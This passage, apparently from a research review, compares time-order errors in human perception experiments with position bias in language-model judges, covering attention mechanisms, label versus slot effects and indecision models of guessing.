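Jamieson and Petrusic tested the button explanation by changing the question. At the start of each trial, a screen showed the word "shorter" or "longer". The letter X then appeared twice, and the participant pressed button 1 or button 2 to pick the interval that fitted the word. Someone who preferred button 2 would seem to overestimate the second interval when asked for the longer one and underestimate it when asked for the shorter one, so the time-order error would reverse with the question.

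The time-order error did not reverse for any of the five participants when the question changed from which interval was shorter to which was longer. One participant compared intervals of 5,115 and 5,415 milliseconds. When the shorter interval came first, this participant was right on 100% of the trials asking for the shorter interval and 94% of those asking for the longer. When the longer interval came first, the participant was right on 38% of trials for both questions. Some participants preferred one button, but never strongly enough to change the direction of the error.

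In a later study by the same researchers, *Pairing effects and time-order errors in duration discrimination* (1975), participants reproduced the durations instead of comparing them. They underestimated the first duration in a pair and overestimated the second, relative to four-second durations presented alone. Both errors shrank as the gap between the two durations grew. Because participants weren't choosing between answers, a preference for one answer can't explain these errors.

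Hellström also varied the question, first with tone durations in 1977 and then in the loudness experiment, where half the listeners judged whether the first tone was louder or softer and half judged the second. For 50-decibel tones in a session with 70-decibel ones, listeners judging the first tone chose the first as louder 255 times and the second 68 times. Listeners judging the second tone chose the first as louder 294 times and the second 96 times. Both groups chose the first tone more often, whereas a preference for the word "louder" would have pushed them in opposite directions.

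This comparison also tested for a subtler bias. Listeners might think of the whole pair as "loud" or "soft" and let that word influence their answer. On loud pairs, they would then tend to call whichever tone they were judging the louder one. If so, the effect of level should have reversed between the two groups, but it didn't.

None of this rules out a biased criterion. If a participant calls the first interval longer only when it exceeds the second by some margin, rewording the question might not change that margin. Jamieson and Petrusic argue that, to explain their results, the margin would have to be on the same side for nearly everyone and shrink as the gap grew. With five-second stimuli and a short gap, 22 of their 23 participants had negative errors. In Hellström's data, the margin would have to change sign with loudness. He concedes that a sufficiently complicated set of decision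 rules could fit, but thinks a perceptual cause is much more plausible.

Miguel García-Pérez and Rocío Alcalá-Quintana do not accept that the evidence requires unequal perception of the two slots. *A model for the time-order error in contrast discrimination* (2011) attributes the error to temporary desensitisation, overly short gaps between stimuli or trials, and response bias, all acting on a single underlying mechanism. Their later work emphasises guessing. A participant who perceives no difference but must name a winner may habitually guess one slot, which shifts the curve even if the participant perceives both slots equally (a later section sets out the model).

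Guessing explains well why some people lean more than others. It explains the reversal by level less well, because listeners would have to change their preferred guess between soft and loud pairs, whichever tone they were judging. Schumacher and Voss (2023) conclude in *Duration discrimination* that the experiments have to some extent invalidated a pure response-bias account, but that no one can yet rule out a contribution from biased decisions.

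A biased criterion can also hide a perceptual error. Some earlier studies of duration did not report a time-order error, and Jamieson and Petrusic noticed that these studies gave participants long practice and told them whether their answers were right. People who learn that they pick the second interval too often can compensate by requiring more evidence before choosing it. Their answers then look unbiased, even though the second interval may seem just as long to them as before. This is conjecture, but it would explain why some studies reported the error and others did not.

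### Testing the reference level

If a reference level distorts the comparison, changing that level should change the error. Hellström's group tested this in 2020 with students at the University of Bern. In the first two experiments, each block of trials used one standard of 100, 215, 464 or 1,000 milliseconds, and a 900-millisecond gap separated the two intervals. The first experiment used bursts of noise (61 students after exclusions), and the second used silent intervals marked by brief flashes (50). A third experiment, with 65 other students, also used flashes but mixed two standards in each block, 100 with 215 and 464 with 1,000.

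Mixing the standards within a block should pull the reference level towards the middle of the block's range. Participants don't know which standard is coming before the first interval, but they can adjust before the second because they have heard the first. The perceived length of the first interval should therefore shift further towards the middle than that of the second, so that short first intervals seem too long and long ones too short. The researchers calculated the expected changes in the error, as a percentage of the standard, and compared them with the difference between the second and third experiments.

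| Standard | Mixed with | Predicted change | Observed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 215 ms | +11.0 | +5.2 |
| 215 ms | 100 ms | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| 464 ms | 1,000 ms | +15.9 | +6.0 |
| 1,000 ms | 464 ms | −12.6 | −8.7 |

All four changes are in the predicted direction, although most are smaller than predicted. This is strong evidence that other stimuli in a session alter the error, but weaker evidence for Hellström's version of the process, because the internal reference model would produce the same zigzag. Its reference would also settle somewhere between the two standards.

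The first two experiments distinguish the models better. With only one standard per block, the group estimated that the reference level was 26% below the standard for noise bursts and 15% below it for flashes. An average of only the block's intervals would not normally be so low. However, the fits behind these estimates were rough, and the full model explained only 13% to 15% of the variance when fitted directly to the individual measurements. The researchers also found a possible response bias towards "first longer" of about 3.5% of the standard, which differed considerably between people.

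### Can the first item count for more?

The models differ most on positive Type B effects. In the 2020 experiments, the effect was negative for one-second intervals but seemed to turn positive for the shortest ones. The clearest case was the 100-millisecond standard in the third experiment, where students were more sensitive when the comparison came first (*p* < 0.001). If the reversal is real, the first item can outweigh the second, and the internal reference model is wrong.

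In a 2024 meta-analysis, Ellinghaus and colleagues pooled the available measurements from 20 studies of duration and 6 of other attributes, such as brightness and weight. To put every study on one scale, they divided the difference between the two limens by its variation across people.

| Studies | Pooled Type B effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Duration, all | −0.61 | −0.82 to −0.40 |
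| Duration, longer standards | −0.67 | −0.87 to −0.48 |
| Duration, standards under 500 ms | −0.23 | −0.51 to 0.05 |
| Other attributes | −0.86 | −1.07 to −0.65 |

People generally give more weight to the second item in a comparison, and not only when they compare durations. For short durations, the average effect could be zero, possibly because positive and negative effects cancel out.

García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana also argued that the Type B effect in one influential study was an artifact of fitting the wrong curve and not allowing for lapses of attention, which can make a curve look flatter than it is. Ellinghaus and colleagues reply that the studies in their analysis estimated the limens in very different ways, so one faulty procedure is unlikely to have produced the effect in all of them. That seems right for the overall effect, but it leaves open whether a different procedure produced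 the positive results.

Kelber and colleagues suspect that the measurement procedure produced the positive Type B effects that Hellström and his collaborators had reported in seven conditions. All seven used an adaptive staircase, which shortens the comparison after one answer and lengthens it after the other, until it hovers around the duration that the participant calls longer 25% or 75% of the time. With a very short standard, a descending staircase can approach zero milliseconds before it reaches the 25% point. The estimated limen is then wrong, and a sideways shift of the psychometric curve can be mistaken for a change in its slope. In exploratory simulations of such conditions, participants who followed the internal reference model sometimes appeared to have positive Type B effects.

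In their own 2026 study, Kelber and colleagues used the method of constant stimuli, which presents a fixed set of comparisons in random order and measures the whole psychometric curve. Participants judged how long a red light stayed on in half the experiments and how long it stayed off in the other half. The standard lasted 80 or 500 milliseconds, and the gap between the two intervals was 200 or 900 milliseconds. The four experiments, each with 40 people and 720 trials per person, covered all eight combinations. These included the short intervals and gaps at which Hellström's theory predicts that the first item has the greater weight.

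The Type B effect was negative in all eight, though weaker with the 200-millisecond gap, especially for the short standard. The researchers had replaced 18 participants whose curves were nearly flat, but the effect was also negative in the original samples.

This makes the positive effects look doubtful for visual durations. It doesn't settle the matter for sounds, where an earlier study with constant stimuli found that the effect vanished when both the intervals and the gap were short. It also doesn't explain away Hellström's loudness results, which did not come from staircases. Ulrich and Bausenhart helped create the internal reference model, and each camp's experiments have tended to support its own model. Both camps agree, though, that the two items often have unequal weights, and that the second usually has more. A difference model with a biased criterion cannot reproduce unequal weights.

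### Colour patterns and jingles

Judging which of two responses is better is more like choosing between two pieces of music than like timing a flash. In 1967 the psychologist Koh had people compare musical excerpts that others had rated as equally pleasant. The listeners tended to prefer the second of two pleasant excerpts and the first of two unpleasant ones. The sensation-weighting model gives this result if the second excerpt has the greater weight. The first excerpt then seems closer to neutral, which makes pleasant music less appealing and unpleasant music easier to tolerate.

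Hellström looked for the weights directly in *Time-Order Effects for Aesthetic Preference*. In one experiment, 32 students saw pairs of two-coloured patterns for a tenth of a second each. In another, 30 people heard pairs of seven-note jingles. Each experiment used five items, and each person judged 80 pairs, covering every possible pairing in both orders with four different time gaps between the items. Participants pressed 1 or 2 for the item they preferred, or 0 if they could not decide.

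Hellström estimated the value of each item to each participant from how often that participant chose it, counting both orders. He then calculated two weights, which measure how strongly the choices depended on the values of the first and second items. If order made no difference, the weights would be equal. The second item had the greater weight for both patterns (*p* = 0.021) and jingles (*p* = 0.010).

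The participants also leaned slightly towards the second slot overall, though this could have been chance. Hellström thought the lean was real and suggested that the grey screen and the computer's fan noise, which were less attractive than the stimuli, had lowered the reference level. Later versions of the experiments, with about 80 people each, support the unequal weights but not this explanation. The second jingle's weight was 38% greater than the first's, and the second pattern's was 14% greater. The overall lean was about one percentage point or less, and in one sample the estimated reference level was above the average pattern.

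These people would pass a check of their first-slot share because they did not favour either slot on average, but they favoured the second item when both were attractive and the first when both were unattractive. Eighty-two people, more than half of whom had also judged the successive pairs, compared two patterns shown side by side. The left and right patterns had nearly equal weights, which suggests that the imbalance depends on seeing one item after the other.

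In survey questions, naming an alternative first can make people choose it more or less often. In a survey that Hellström cites, 35% of students said tennis was more exciting than soccer when the question named tennis first, and 77% did when it named soccer first. Asked whether their male or female teachers had been more empathic, 12% chose the men when the question named them second and 55% when it named them first. Hellström proposes that the first alternative again had the lower weight, which would favour the second of two popular sports and the first of two groups that students did not find especially empathic. But nobody had measured how attractive the alternatives were, so Hellström was fitting the explanation to the results.

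When he and a colleague later measured it, the difference in weights was in the opposite direction. They printed pairs such as "apple" and "pear", or "headache" and "stomach ache", one above the other, with statements of the form "I like more than" in between. For 174 participants, the upper word, which was the subject of the sentence, had a weight of 0.72 and the lower word had a weight of 0.65. People tended to prefer the upper of two attractive things and the lower of two unattractive ones. With another 168 participants, they printed the words side by side and replaced the sentences with arrows pointing to the preferred item. Both words then had a weight of 0.76. The phrasing of the question can therefore help determine which item gets more weight, at least for written alternatives.

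## Do AI judges weigh the first and second response differently?

AI judges and human participants both change their verdicts when two items swap places, but the causes can differ. In people, much of the effect seems to come from weighting the first and second items unequally. If a language model also weights the two responses unequally, it will favor one position when the responses are good and the other when they are bad, so a constant preference for one position won't describe its bias.

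### Where order enters a transformer

Nearly all language-model judges are transformers. A transformer splits its prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a list of numbers, which it revises over many layers. Most operations in a layer handle each token separately and give the same result wherever the token is in the prompt. The exception is attention, which updates each token's list using a weighted mixture of information from other tokens.

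*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces all effects of order to two parts of the attention step, the causal mask and the position encoding. The causal mask lets a token draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so only the second response's tokens can take in information from the other response. The position encoding makes attention depend on the tokens' positions, usually on how far apart they are.

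The causal mask tends to favour early tokens. Suppose a prompt has three tokens, and each attends equally to itself and to everything before it. After one layer, the third token is an equal blend of all three. The second layer blends them again, but half of the second token's content now comes from the first, so the third token ends up with 61% of its content from the first token, 28% from the second and 11% from itself. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that in a network made only of causally masked attention layers, the first token's share approaches 100% as layers are added, even if attention isn't equal.

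Real transformers also carry each token's own representation forward from layer to layer, which works against this drift. And the first token in a judge's prompt usually belongs to the instructions, not to either response. The theorem gives a reason to expect a pull towards the first response, but it doesn't estimate the size of that pull.

Position encodings often pull the other way, because many of them weaken attention over distance. The simplest kind subtracts a penalty *m* from the attention score for each token of distance. Wu and colleagues calculated that after *t* layers, the most influential token lies about

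$$\frac{t}{e^m - 1}$$

tokens back. With 32 layers, that is roughly 300 tokens for a penalty of 0.1 and 3,200 for a penalty of 0.01. If a judge has just read two responses of 500 tokens each, the larger penalty favours the second response and the smaller one favours the first.

Training data also affects which positions a network favours. Wu and colleagues trained small attention-only networks to find the item in a list that matched a query. When the match was equally likely to be anywhere in the training lists, deeper networks relied more on early items, whatever the position encoding. When the match was always at the start or the end, networks with position encodings learned to favour both ends.

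The architecture therefore doesn't determine which response benefits. Wang and colleagues' results on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which one is known to be better, also support this. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model strongly favoured the second response, choosing correctly on 29.5% of pairs when the better response came first and 76.6% when it came second. The 110-billion-parameter model in the same family favoured the first response, choosing correctly on 87.2% of pairs when the better response came first and 75.7% when it came second.

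### Intervening on attention

Wang and colleagues also blocked attention between the two responses, leaving the position encoding in place. If that attention always favoured the first response, blocking it should push every judge towards the second. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning pairs. A positive difference means the judge leans towards the first response.

| Judge | Attention between responses | Better response first | Better response second | Difference |
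|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | normal | 80.3% | 66.0% | +14.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | blocked | 43.7% | 66.7% | −23.0 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | normal | 62.1% | 54.3% | +7.8 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | blocked | 60.7% | 44.1% | +16.6 |

Llama moved sharply towards the second slot, but Qwen moved further towards the first. They also moved in opposite directions on the full benchmark. Blocking attention removes information the judges normally use, so these changes don't isolate the causal mask's effect. Still, they are hard to reconcile with a simple rule that causal attention favours whichever response comes first.

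Wang and colleagues then removed both sources of order at once with a method called PINE. It lets each response attend to the other in full. When a response's tokens attend, PINE treats that response as the later of the two. For the tokens that follow both responses, it places the response that receives more attention closer, calculating that attention without position information. None of these steps depends on the original order, which proves mathematically that the output doesn't either. The proof also confirms that the order of two blocks of text can matter only through the mask and the position encoding. PINE requires access to the model's internals and takes about twice as long to run.

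PINE also seems to make judges more accurate, but the size of the gain is doubtful. Wang and colleagues report that it raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy on reasoning pairs from 65.3%, with the responses in random order, to 73.4%. But without PINE, the same judge scored 80.3% in one order and 66.0% in the other, so random order should score about 73%. Measured against the average of the two orders, PINE's gain was almost zero for this model and about 3.5 points for Llama-3-70B, compared with a reported 8.7.

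### Slot or label?

Most prompts call the first response "A" and the second "B", so a judge that picks the first response too often might favour either the first slot or the letter A. Swapping the responses can't show which, because the labels stay with the slots. PINE doesn't settle this either. If the label is part of the block of text that PINE reorders, PINE treats it as content, and a preference for the letter remains.

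An experimenter can separate the effect of a response's label from the effect of its position by changing the two independently. *Unveiling Selection Biases* (2024) did this with multiple-choice questions, changing the option symbols, the order of the options, or both. Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, applied the idea to pairwise judgments. They tested Jev, Clef Flash and Perplexity Decider, three models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Each model judged 1,500 pairs of short humorous texts, 1,500 of responses to requests and 1,500 of summaries.

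Each pair appeared in four versions. Write $p_{1A}$ for the probability of choosing a particular text when it is first and has the label A, $p_{2B}$ when it is second and has the label B, and so on. Then

$$\text{slot effect} = \frac{(p_{1A} + p_{1B}) - (p_{2A} + p_{2B})}{2}$$

$$\text{label effect} = \frac{(p_{1A} + p_{2A}) - (p_{1B} + p_{2B})}{2}$$

The two effects add up to $p_{1A} - p_{2B}$, the difference that an ordinary swap measures. The table gives both effects in percentage points, with their sum in the last column. Positive numbers favour the first slot or the label A.

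| Model | Task | Slot effect | Label effect | Ordinary swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | humour | −2.3 | −3.9 | −6.2 |
| Jev | helpfulness | −2.3 | +1.6 | −0.7 |
| Jev | summaries | −6.1 | +0.5 | −5.6 |
| Clef Flash | humour | 0.0 | +8.6 | +8.6 |
| Clef Flash | helpfulness | −0.1 | +4.7 | +4.6 |
| Clef Flash | summaries | 0.0 | −8.2 | −8.2 |
| Perplexity Decider | humour | +4.6 | +1.5 | +6.1 |
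| Perplexity Decider | helpfulness | −4.4 | +0.4 | −4.0 |
| Perplexity Decider | summaries | −0.4 | +1.4 | +1.0 |

Clef Flash's choices depend on the letters and hardly at all on the slot, but an ordinary swap test would show a bias towards the first slot on humour and the second on summaries. On helpfulness, a swap test would find almost no bias in Jev, because its biases towards the second slot and the letter A nearly cancel.

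The label effect was about the same size in either slot, differing by at most 0.30 points. The preferences for label and position therefore seem to be separate faults that need separate fixes. A developer could deal with a label preference by assigning the letters at random, without moving the responses.

Labels don't explain every order effect. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) gave models long lists of options and found that they chose early options more often as the lists grew. The models still preferred early options when the numbering was reversed, so in that test they were following position in the list.

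### The slot next to the article

Moving the *Guardian* article from before the summaries to after them switched which slot DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured. For each layout, the table shows how often each of the four judges that Zarei and colleagues tested picked the same slot in both orders.

| Judge | Article before: first slot twice | Article before: second slot twice | Article after: first slot twice | Article after: second slot twice |
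|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7% | 17.3% | 10.2% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4% | 11.7% | 8.4% | 40.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3% | 5.9% | 11.3% | 12.3% |

The first slot is next to the article when the article comes before the summaries, and the second slot is next to it when the article comes after them. Zarei and colleagues point out that the slot next to the article received more of the flips in seven of the eight settings, although the margin in one of those seven was a single percentage point.

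The exception, GPT-4o-mini with the article first, still partly fits the pattern. It leaned towards the second slot by 26 points when the article came last, but by only 7 points when the article came first. Moving the article to the front shifted all four judges towards the first slot, by between 14 and 70 points. The judges seem to favour the response nearer the article, with a separate lean towards one slot that differs from judge to judge.

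It is less clear why the article has this effect. A judge has to relate each summary to the article, so a position encoding that weakens attention over distance would favour the nearer summary. But each summary is only about a tenth of the article's length, so measured from centre to centre, the far summary is only about 18% further from the article than the near one. That seems a small difference to produce a shift of 70 points.

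Moving the article also changes which tokens the causal mask lets the judge's other tokens attend to. Tokens in both summaries can attend to the article when it comes first, but when it comes last, only the article's tokens can attend to the summaries. Putting the article between the summaries would make both adjacent to it, which would help show whether adjacency itself matters.

Layout can't be the whole explanation, because judges given identical prompts can have opposite position biases. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) asked six open models to grade single texts by choosing from a list of five scores. They rotated the list so that each score appeared equally often in each position, so a judge without a position bias would choose each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position 27.8% of the time and the last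 16.8%, while Gemma-3-27B chose the first 11.5% and the last 31.4%. Because the models were choosing scores from a list, these results are only indirect evidence about comparisons between responses.

### Human and model causes compared

Fading memory is an unlikely cause in a language model. Both responses stay unchanged in the context until the model gives its verdict, so a pause between them would make no difference. A position encoding can weaken attention to the earlier response, much as forgetting would, but the weakening depends on the number of tokens. The causal mask can also outweigh this effect.

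Having both responses available makes the judge's task more like comparing two items side by side. When people make such comparisons, they tend to overestimate or underestimate the left item relative to the right, which is called the space-order error. This error can behave quite differently from the time-order error. In *Time- and Space-Order Effects in Timed Brightness Discrimination of Paired Visual Stimuli* (Patching, Englund and Hellström, 2008), 40 people compared the brightness of two spots shown one after the other, and another 40 compared spots shown together.

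When the spots appeared one after the other, the second had the greater weight at every gap from 0.4 to 3.2 seconds, and the imbalance was largest at the longest gap. When they appeared together, the two weights did not differ reliably at any distance. A later article, *Time- and Space-Order Effects in Timed Discrimination of Brightness and Size* (2012), describes order effects that vary with both the magnitude and the separation of the items, so the weights may not be equal in every side-by-side comparison.

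The analogy with side-by-side viewing is limited because a transformer's causal mask keeps any information about the second response out of its representation of the first, and its representation of the second can reflect a comparison with the first. In this respect, the model resembles a person who sees the items one at a time. The tokens that produce the verdict can draw on both responses, but they can't change what the model has already computed for the first.

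People's reference level depends partly on earlier trials, and Hellström's listeners leaned in opposite directions on the same pair depending on the rest of the session. A judge model that receives one pair per prompt carries nothing over from earlier pairs, so it could not do this. It could still have a fixed reference level, acquired in training or set by something in the prompt.

Response bias carries over more directly to AI judges. A preference for the letter A is much like a preference for one button, and researchers can test for both by changing the question. Reversing the question did not reverse the time-order error in Jamieson and Petrusic's participants. When Agrawal and Mamidi asked their models for the worse text instead of the better one, Clef Flash chose the same text as both more helpful and less helpful on 67.7% of pairs. Its agreement with human preferences fell from 61.9%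 to 46.1%, while the other two models' fell by only about a point on the same task. Clef Flash's verdicts evidently depend on something besides perceived quality, though the model may also just be poor at following a reversed question.

Models also differ from people when the items are pieces of evidence instead of rival responses. The order effect in people depends partly on whether they update their beliefs as the evidence arrives or only at the end. *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans* reports that many models don't follow this pattern, and that newer models have stronger positional biases than their predecessors.

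### A test for unequal weights

Different mechanisms can produce the same pattern of verdicts. A transformer could weight the first and second responses unequally for reasons unrelated to memory, and an experimenter can test for unequal weighting without knowing its cause.

Give each response a quality *q*, and let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the weights of the first and second slots. When response *i* is first and response *j* is second, the log-odds of choosing the first slot are

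$$\ell_{ij} = w_1q_i - w_2q_j + c$$

where *c* is a constant preference for the first slot. After the swap, they are

$$\ell_{ji} = w_1q_j - w_2q_i + c$$

If the judge satisfies the balance condition, the two values are equal and opposite and add up to zero. Any other sum reveals a lean. Half the sum, which is also half the difference between response *i*'s log-odds in the two orders, is

$$\frac{\ell_{ij} + \ell_{ji}}{2} = (w_1 - w_2)\frac{q_i + q_j}{2} + c$$

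The difference in quality between the two responses cancels out, leaving only their average quality. If the weights are equal, the lean is *c* for every pair, whatever their quality. If the weights are unequal, the lean changes steadily with the average.

Suppose that $w_1$ is 0.8, $w_2$ is 1 and *c* is zero. The table shows what happens when the two responses are equally good.

| Quality of both responses | Log-odds for the first slot | First slot chosen |
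|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 | 45% |
| 5 | 4 − 5 = −1.0 | 27% |
| −5 | −4 + 5 = +1.0 | 73% |

This judge leans slightly towards the second slot on mediocre pairs, strongly towards the second slot on good pairs, and towards the first slot on bad pairs. On a set with equal numbers of pairs at 5 and −5, it would choose the first slot exactly 50% of the time.

Shifting the zero point of the quality scale by adding 5 to every score changes nothing in the Bradley-Terry model, but here it changes every lean by $5(w_1 - w_2)$, which looks just like a change in *c*. The test can therefore show that the weights differ, but it can't separate a constant slot preference from a reference level. In the sensation-weighting model, the reference levels and the response bias would all be part of *c*.

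The test requires pairs that cover a wide range of quality, and quality ratings that don't come from the verdicts under study. Regressing the log-odds on the sum and the difference of the two qualities gives $(w_1 - w_2)/2$ as the coefficient of the sum. Patching and colleagues ran this regression on their brightness data to check whether a constant bias was enough to explain them.

The experimenter has to estimate the judge's probability of choosing each slot, either by sampling repeated verdicts at a temperature above zero or by reading the probabilities from the model. At temperature zero, the judge in the example would choose the second slot every time on matched pairs of quality 1 and of quality 5, hiding the difference between a slight lean and a strong one.

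A change in the direction of the judge's position preference is stronger evidence than a change in its size. If the judge were just noisier on bad responses, a constant preference for the second slot would shrink on those responses but wouldn't become a preference for the first.

Even a reversal would leave the cause uncertain. A judge could weigh both responses equally but favour one slot more as the pair's average quality rises. If that preference grows in proportion to average quality, its formula can be rearranged into the formula for unequal weights, so this judge would give the same verdicts as one that weighs the responses unequally. An experimenter would have to look inside the model to tell the two judges apart.

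### The evidence so far

No published study seems to have estimated separate weights for the first and second responses in a language-model judge. Zhang and colleagues estimated a single position bias for each of three judges, which cannot show whether the bias varies with response quality. The news summaries in that study already have human ratings, so researchers could test this by using the same analysis to estimate the bias separately for high-rated pairs and low-rated pairs.

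The closest available data come from *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025). GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B compared résumés and chose wall colours for a child's room. The résumés and colours each came in four quality tiers, and the models compared items from the same tier in both orders. The table shows which position each model favoured, where tier 1 is the best.

| Model | Colours: first slot | Colours: second slot | Résumés: first slot | Résumés: second slot |
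|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | top two tiers | bottom two | top tier | bottom three |
| Claude 3 Haiku | top tier | bottom three | top tier | bottom three |
| Llama 3 8B | top three tiers | bottom one | top two tiers | bottom two |

In all six cases, the model favoured the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. This reversal can occur if the model gives the first slot more weight, but not if it only has a constant preference for one slot. The tier at which the reversal happens would then depend on *c*, which could differ between models and tasks.

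People show a similar shift too, although Yin and colleagues believed it was unique to language models. Koh's listeners showed one with music in 1967, but in the opposite direction, leaning towards the second of two pleasant excerpts. The models' pattern is closer to that of people who compared printed words through a sentence and tended to prefer the upper of two attractive things.

Yin and colleagues suggest that the shift arises because a model has an implicit reference point from its training, and inflates options above this point and penalises those below it. This doesn't fully explain the shift, because inflating both options equally would favour neither. The model would have to exaggerate the first option more than the second, which amounts to giving the first more weight.

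The data have several weaknesses as a test of weights. For each model, each colour tier contained a single pair, which the model judged 50 times in each order at each temperature, so anything peculiar to those two colours could have affected the result. The résumé data are a little better, with one pair for each of four professions in every tier. Yin and colleagues also chose colours between which the model had no consistent preference, which probably made the order effects look larger than they usually are but doesn't explain why they reversed. All three models are old, and wall colours are very different from the responses that judges usually compare. Because the data have only four ranked tiers and no numerical qualities, they show the sign of $w_1 - w_2$ but not its size.

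Another possibility is that the models guessed when they detected no difference, and that their guessing habits changed with quality. Yin and colleagues argue that guessing does not fully explain the results. At temperature zero, every model chose the same slot at least 98% of the time in every colour tier, as if it were indifferent to the colours. At a temperature of 1, models showed a significant preference for one of the two colours in eight of the twelve combinations of model and tier. In those cases, the order effect had been overriding a weak but real preference.

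Comparisons of three options only partly fit the weighting account, which predicts that a judge will choose the slot with the most weight when all the options are good and the slot with the least weight when all are poor. GPT-4o-mini chose the middle option every time for the second-lowest colour tier at temperature zero, which fits if it gave the middle slot the least weight. Llama 3 8B's choices don't fit. With colours from the second-best tier, it chose the first and last slots equally often and never the middle, which suggests that the middle had the least weight. It should then have favoured the middle among poor colours, but it favoured the last.

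## Guessing when undecided, and the option to answer "equal"

If order effects arise partly because an undecided judge habitually guesses the same slot, the obvious remedy is to let it answer "equal". Whether this helps depends on which pairs the judge calls equal, because it can also avoid the order effect by answering "equal" for pairs that really differ.

### The indecision model

García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017), in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, turn the guessing explanation into a formal model. As in Thurstone's model, each item produces a normally distributed internal value, here with a standard deviation of 1. The observer subtracts the first value from the second:

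$$D = X_2 - X_1$$

Where Thurstone's model has a single cut-off at zero, the indecision model has two boundaries, δ₁ and δ₂. The observer picks the first item if *D* is below δ₁, picks the second if *D* is above δ₂, and is undecided in between. If the items have mean values μ₁ and μ₂, then *D* has a mean of μ₂ − μ₁ and a variance of 2, so

$$p_{\text{first}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta_1 - (\mu_2-\mu_1)}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad p_{\text{second}} = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta_2 - (\mu_2-\mu_1)}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

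where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The remaining probability, $p_{\text{undecided}}$, belongs to the zone between the boundaries. An observer who may not answer "equal" has to convert it into guesses. If a share κ of the guesses go to the first slot,

$$P(\text{answers "first"}) = p_{\text{first}} + \kappa\, p_{\text{undecided}}$$

With two equal items and boundaries at −1 and 1, the observer is undecided on 52% of trials and perceives each item as greater on 24%. If κ is 0.8, the observer picks the first item on 66% of trials.

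García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana argue that psychophysicists already accept the undecided zone in other tasks. In the standard model of same-different judgments, participants answer "same" whenever the perceived difference is small. The standard model for picking the greater stimulus excludes perceived ties, even though experimenters routinely tell participants to guess if they cannot tell which is greater.

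### What forced choices leave open

An observer with a biased criterion, as in the difference model, can produce almost the same forced choices as one who guesses when undecided. The table compares two invented observers. One has the boundaries and κ given above and is often undecided. The other is never undecided, has 16% more internal noise, and picks the second item only if it seems greater by more than 0.63. The last column shows how the undecided observer would answer if "equal" were allowed.

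| First item's lead | Undecided observer picks first | Decisive observer picks first | Undecided observer with three answers: first / equal / second |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 20% | 20% | 2% / 22% / 76% |
| −1 | 42% | 41% | 8% / 42% / 50% |
| 0 | 66% | 65% | 24% / 52% / 24% |
| 1 | 84% | 84% | 50% / 42% / 8% |
| 2 | 94% | 95% | 76% / 22% / 2% |

The forced choices differ by at most about a point, too little to notice in an ordinary experiment. An analyst who mistook the guesser for the decisive observer would predict the choices well but overestimate the noise. *Interval bias in 2AFC detection tasks* (2011) reports this problem in real data, where the two models fitted forced choices equally well but gave different estimates of what the observers perceived.

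The choice of model can determine whether an experiment detects the illusion that makes vertical lines look longer than horizontal ones. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana refitted the choices of two observers who had compared such lines, with 100 trials in each arrangement at each length. A model with an undecided zone fitted the forced choices about equally well with or without the illusion, but a model with no undecided zone fitted them only when it included the illusion. The same observers had also done the task with a third answer available, and the version without the illusion fitted those data very poorly.

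Offering "equal" as a third answer helps because its frequency shows how wide the undecided zone is. At a lead of zero, the guesser in the table answers "equal" on 52% of trials, while the decisive observer never does. Fechner and most other early psychophysicists used this format, but it fell out of favour when signal detection theory arrived.

García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana tested the gain in accuracy on simulated observers. Estimates were most accurate with three answers, less accurate with a same-or-different question, and least accurate with forced choices. All the simulated observers followed the indecision model, though, so the simulations show which format is best if the model is right, but not whether people follow it.

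### Order effects that survive a third answer

Allowing "equal" removes biased guesses but leaves any bias in the boundaries between answers. With boundaries at −2 and 1, an observer comparing two equal items answers "first" on 8% of trials, "equal" on 68% and "second" on 24%, without ever guessing. In one set of contrast-detection data with three possible answers, order shifted two observers' curves in opposite directions and did not affect a third's.

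According to *Does time ever fly or slow down?*, the curves for the two orders coincide when the boundaries are symmetrical, so any gap between them is due to decisional bias. That inference holds only if the observer weighs both slots equally, because unequal weights would also separate the curves. The indecision model has no term for unequal weights.

Reversing the responses, as Jamieson and Petrusic did, can also separate perception from a response habit. Linares, Aguilar-Lleyda and López-Moliner (2019), in *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making*, asked people whether a striped patch pointed above or below an imagined point on its right. On other trials the point was on its left, so the same tilt required the opposite key.

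Of 32 participants, 30 had a perceptual bias and 15 had a decisional one, and in the first experiment the perceptual biases were about three times as large. The decisional biases were also consistent with a shifted criterion, which can produce bias without an undecided zone. Each trial had only one patch, so the experiment is not direct evidence about slots, but it is a reason not to treat every bias in difficult choices as a guessing habit.

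### Do order effects in models express indifference?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) propose that language models guess when they are undecided. They asked models which of two states of the world they would prefer, such as receiving a pet parrot or seeing AIs gain the right to own property, and required the answer "A" or "B". They asked each question ten times in each order. On pairs where a model did not settle on one outcome, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" in both orders, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B".

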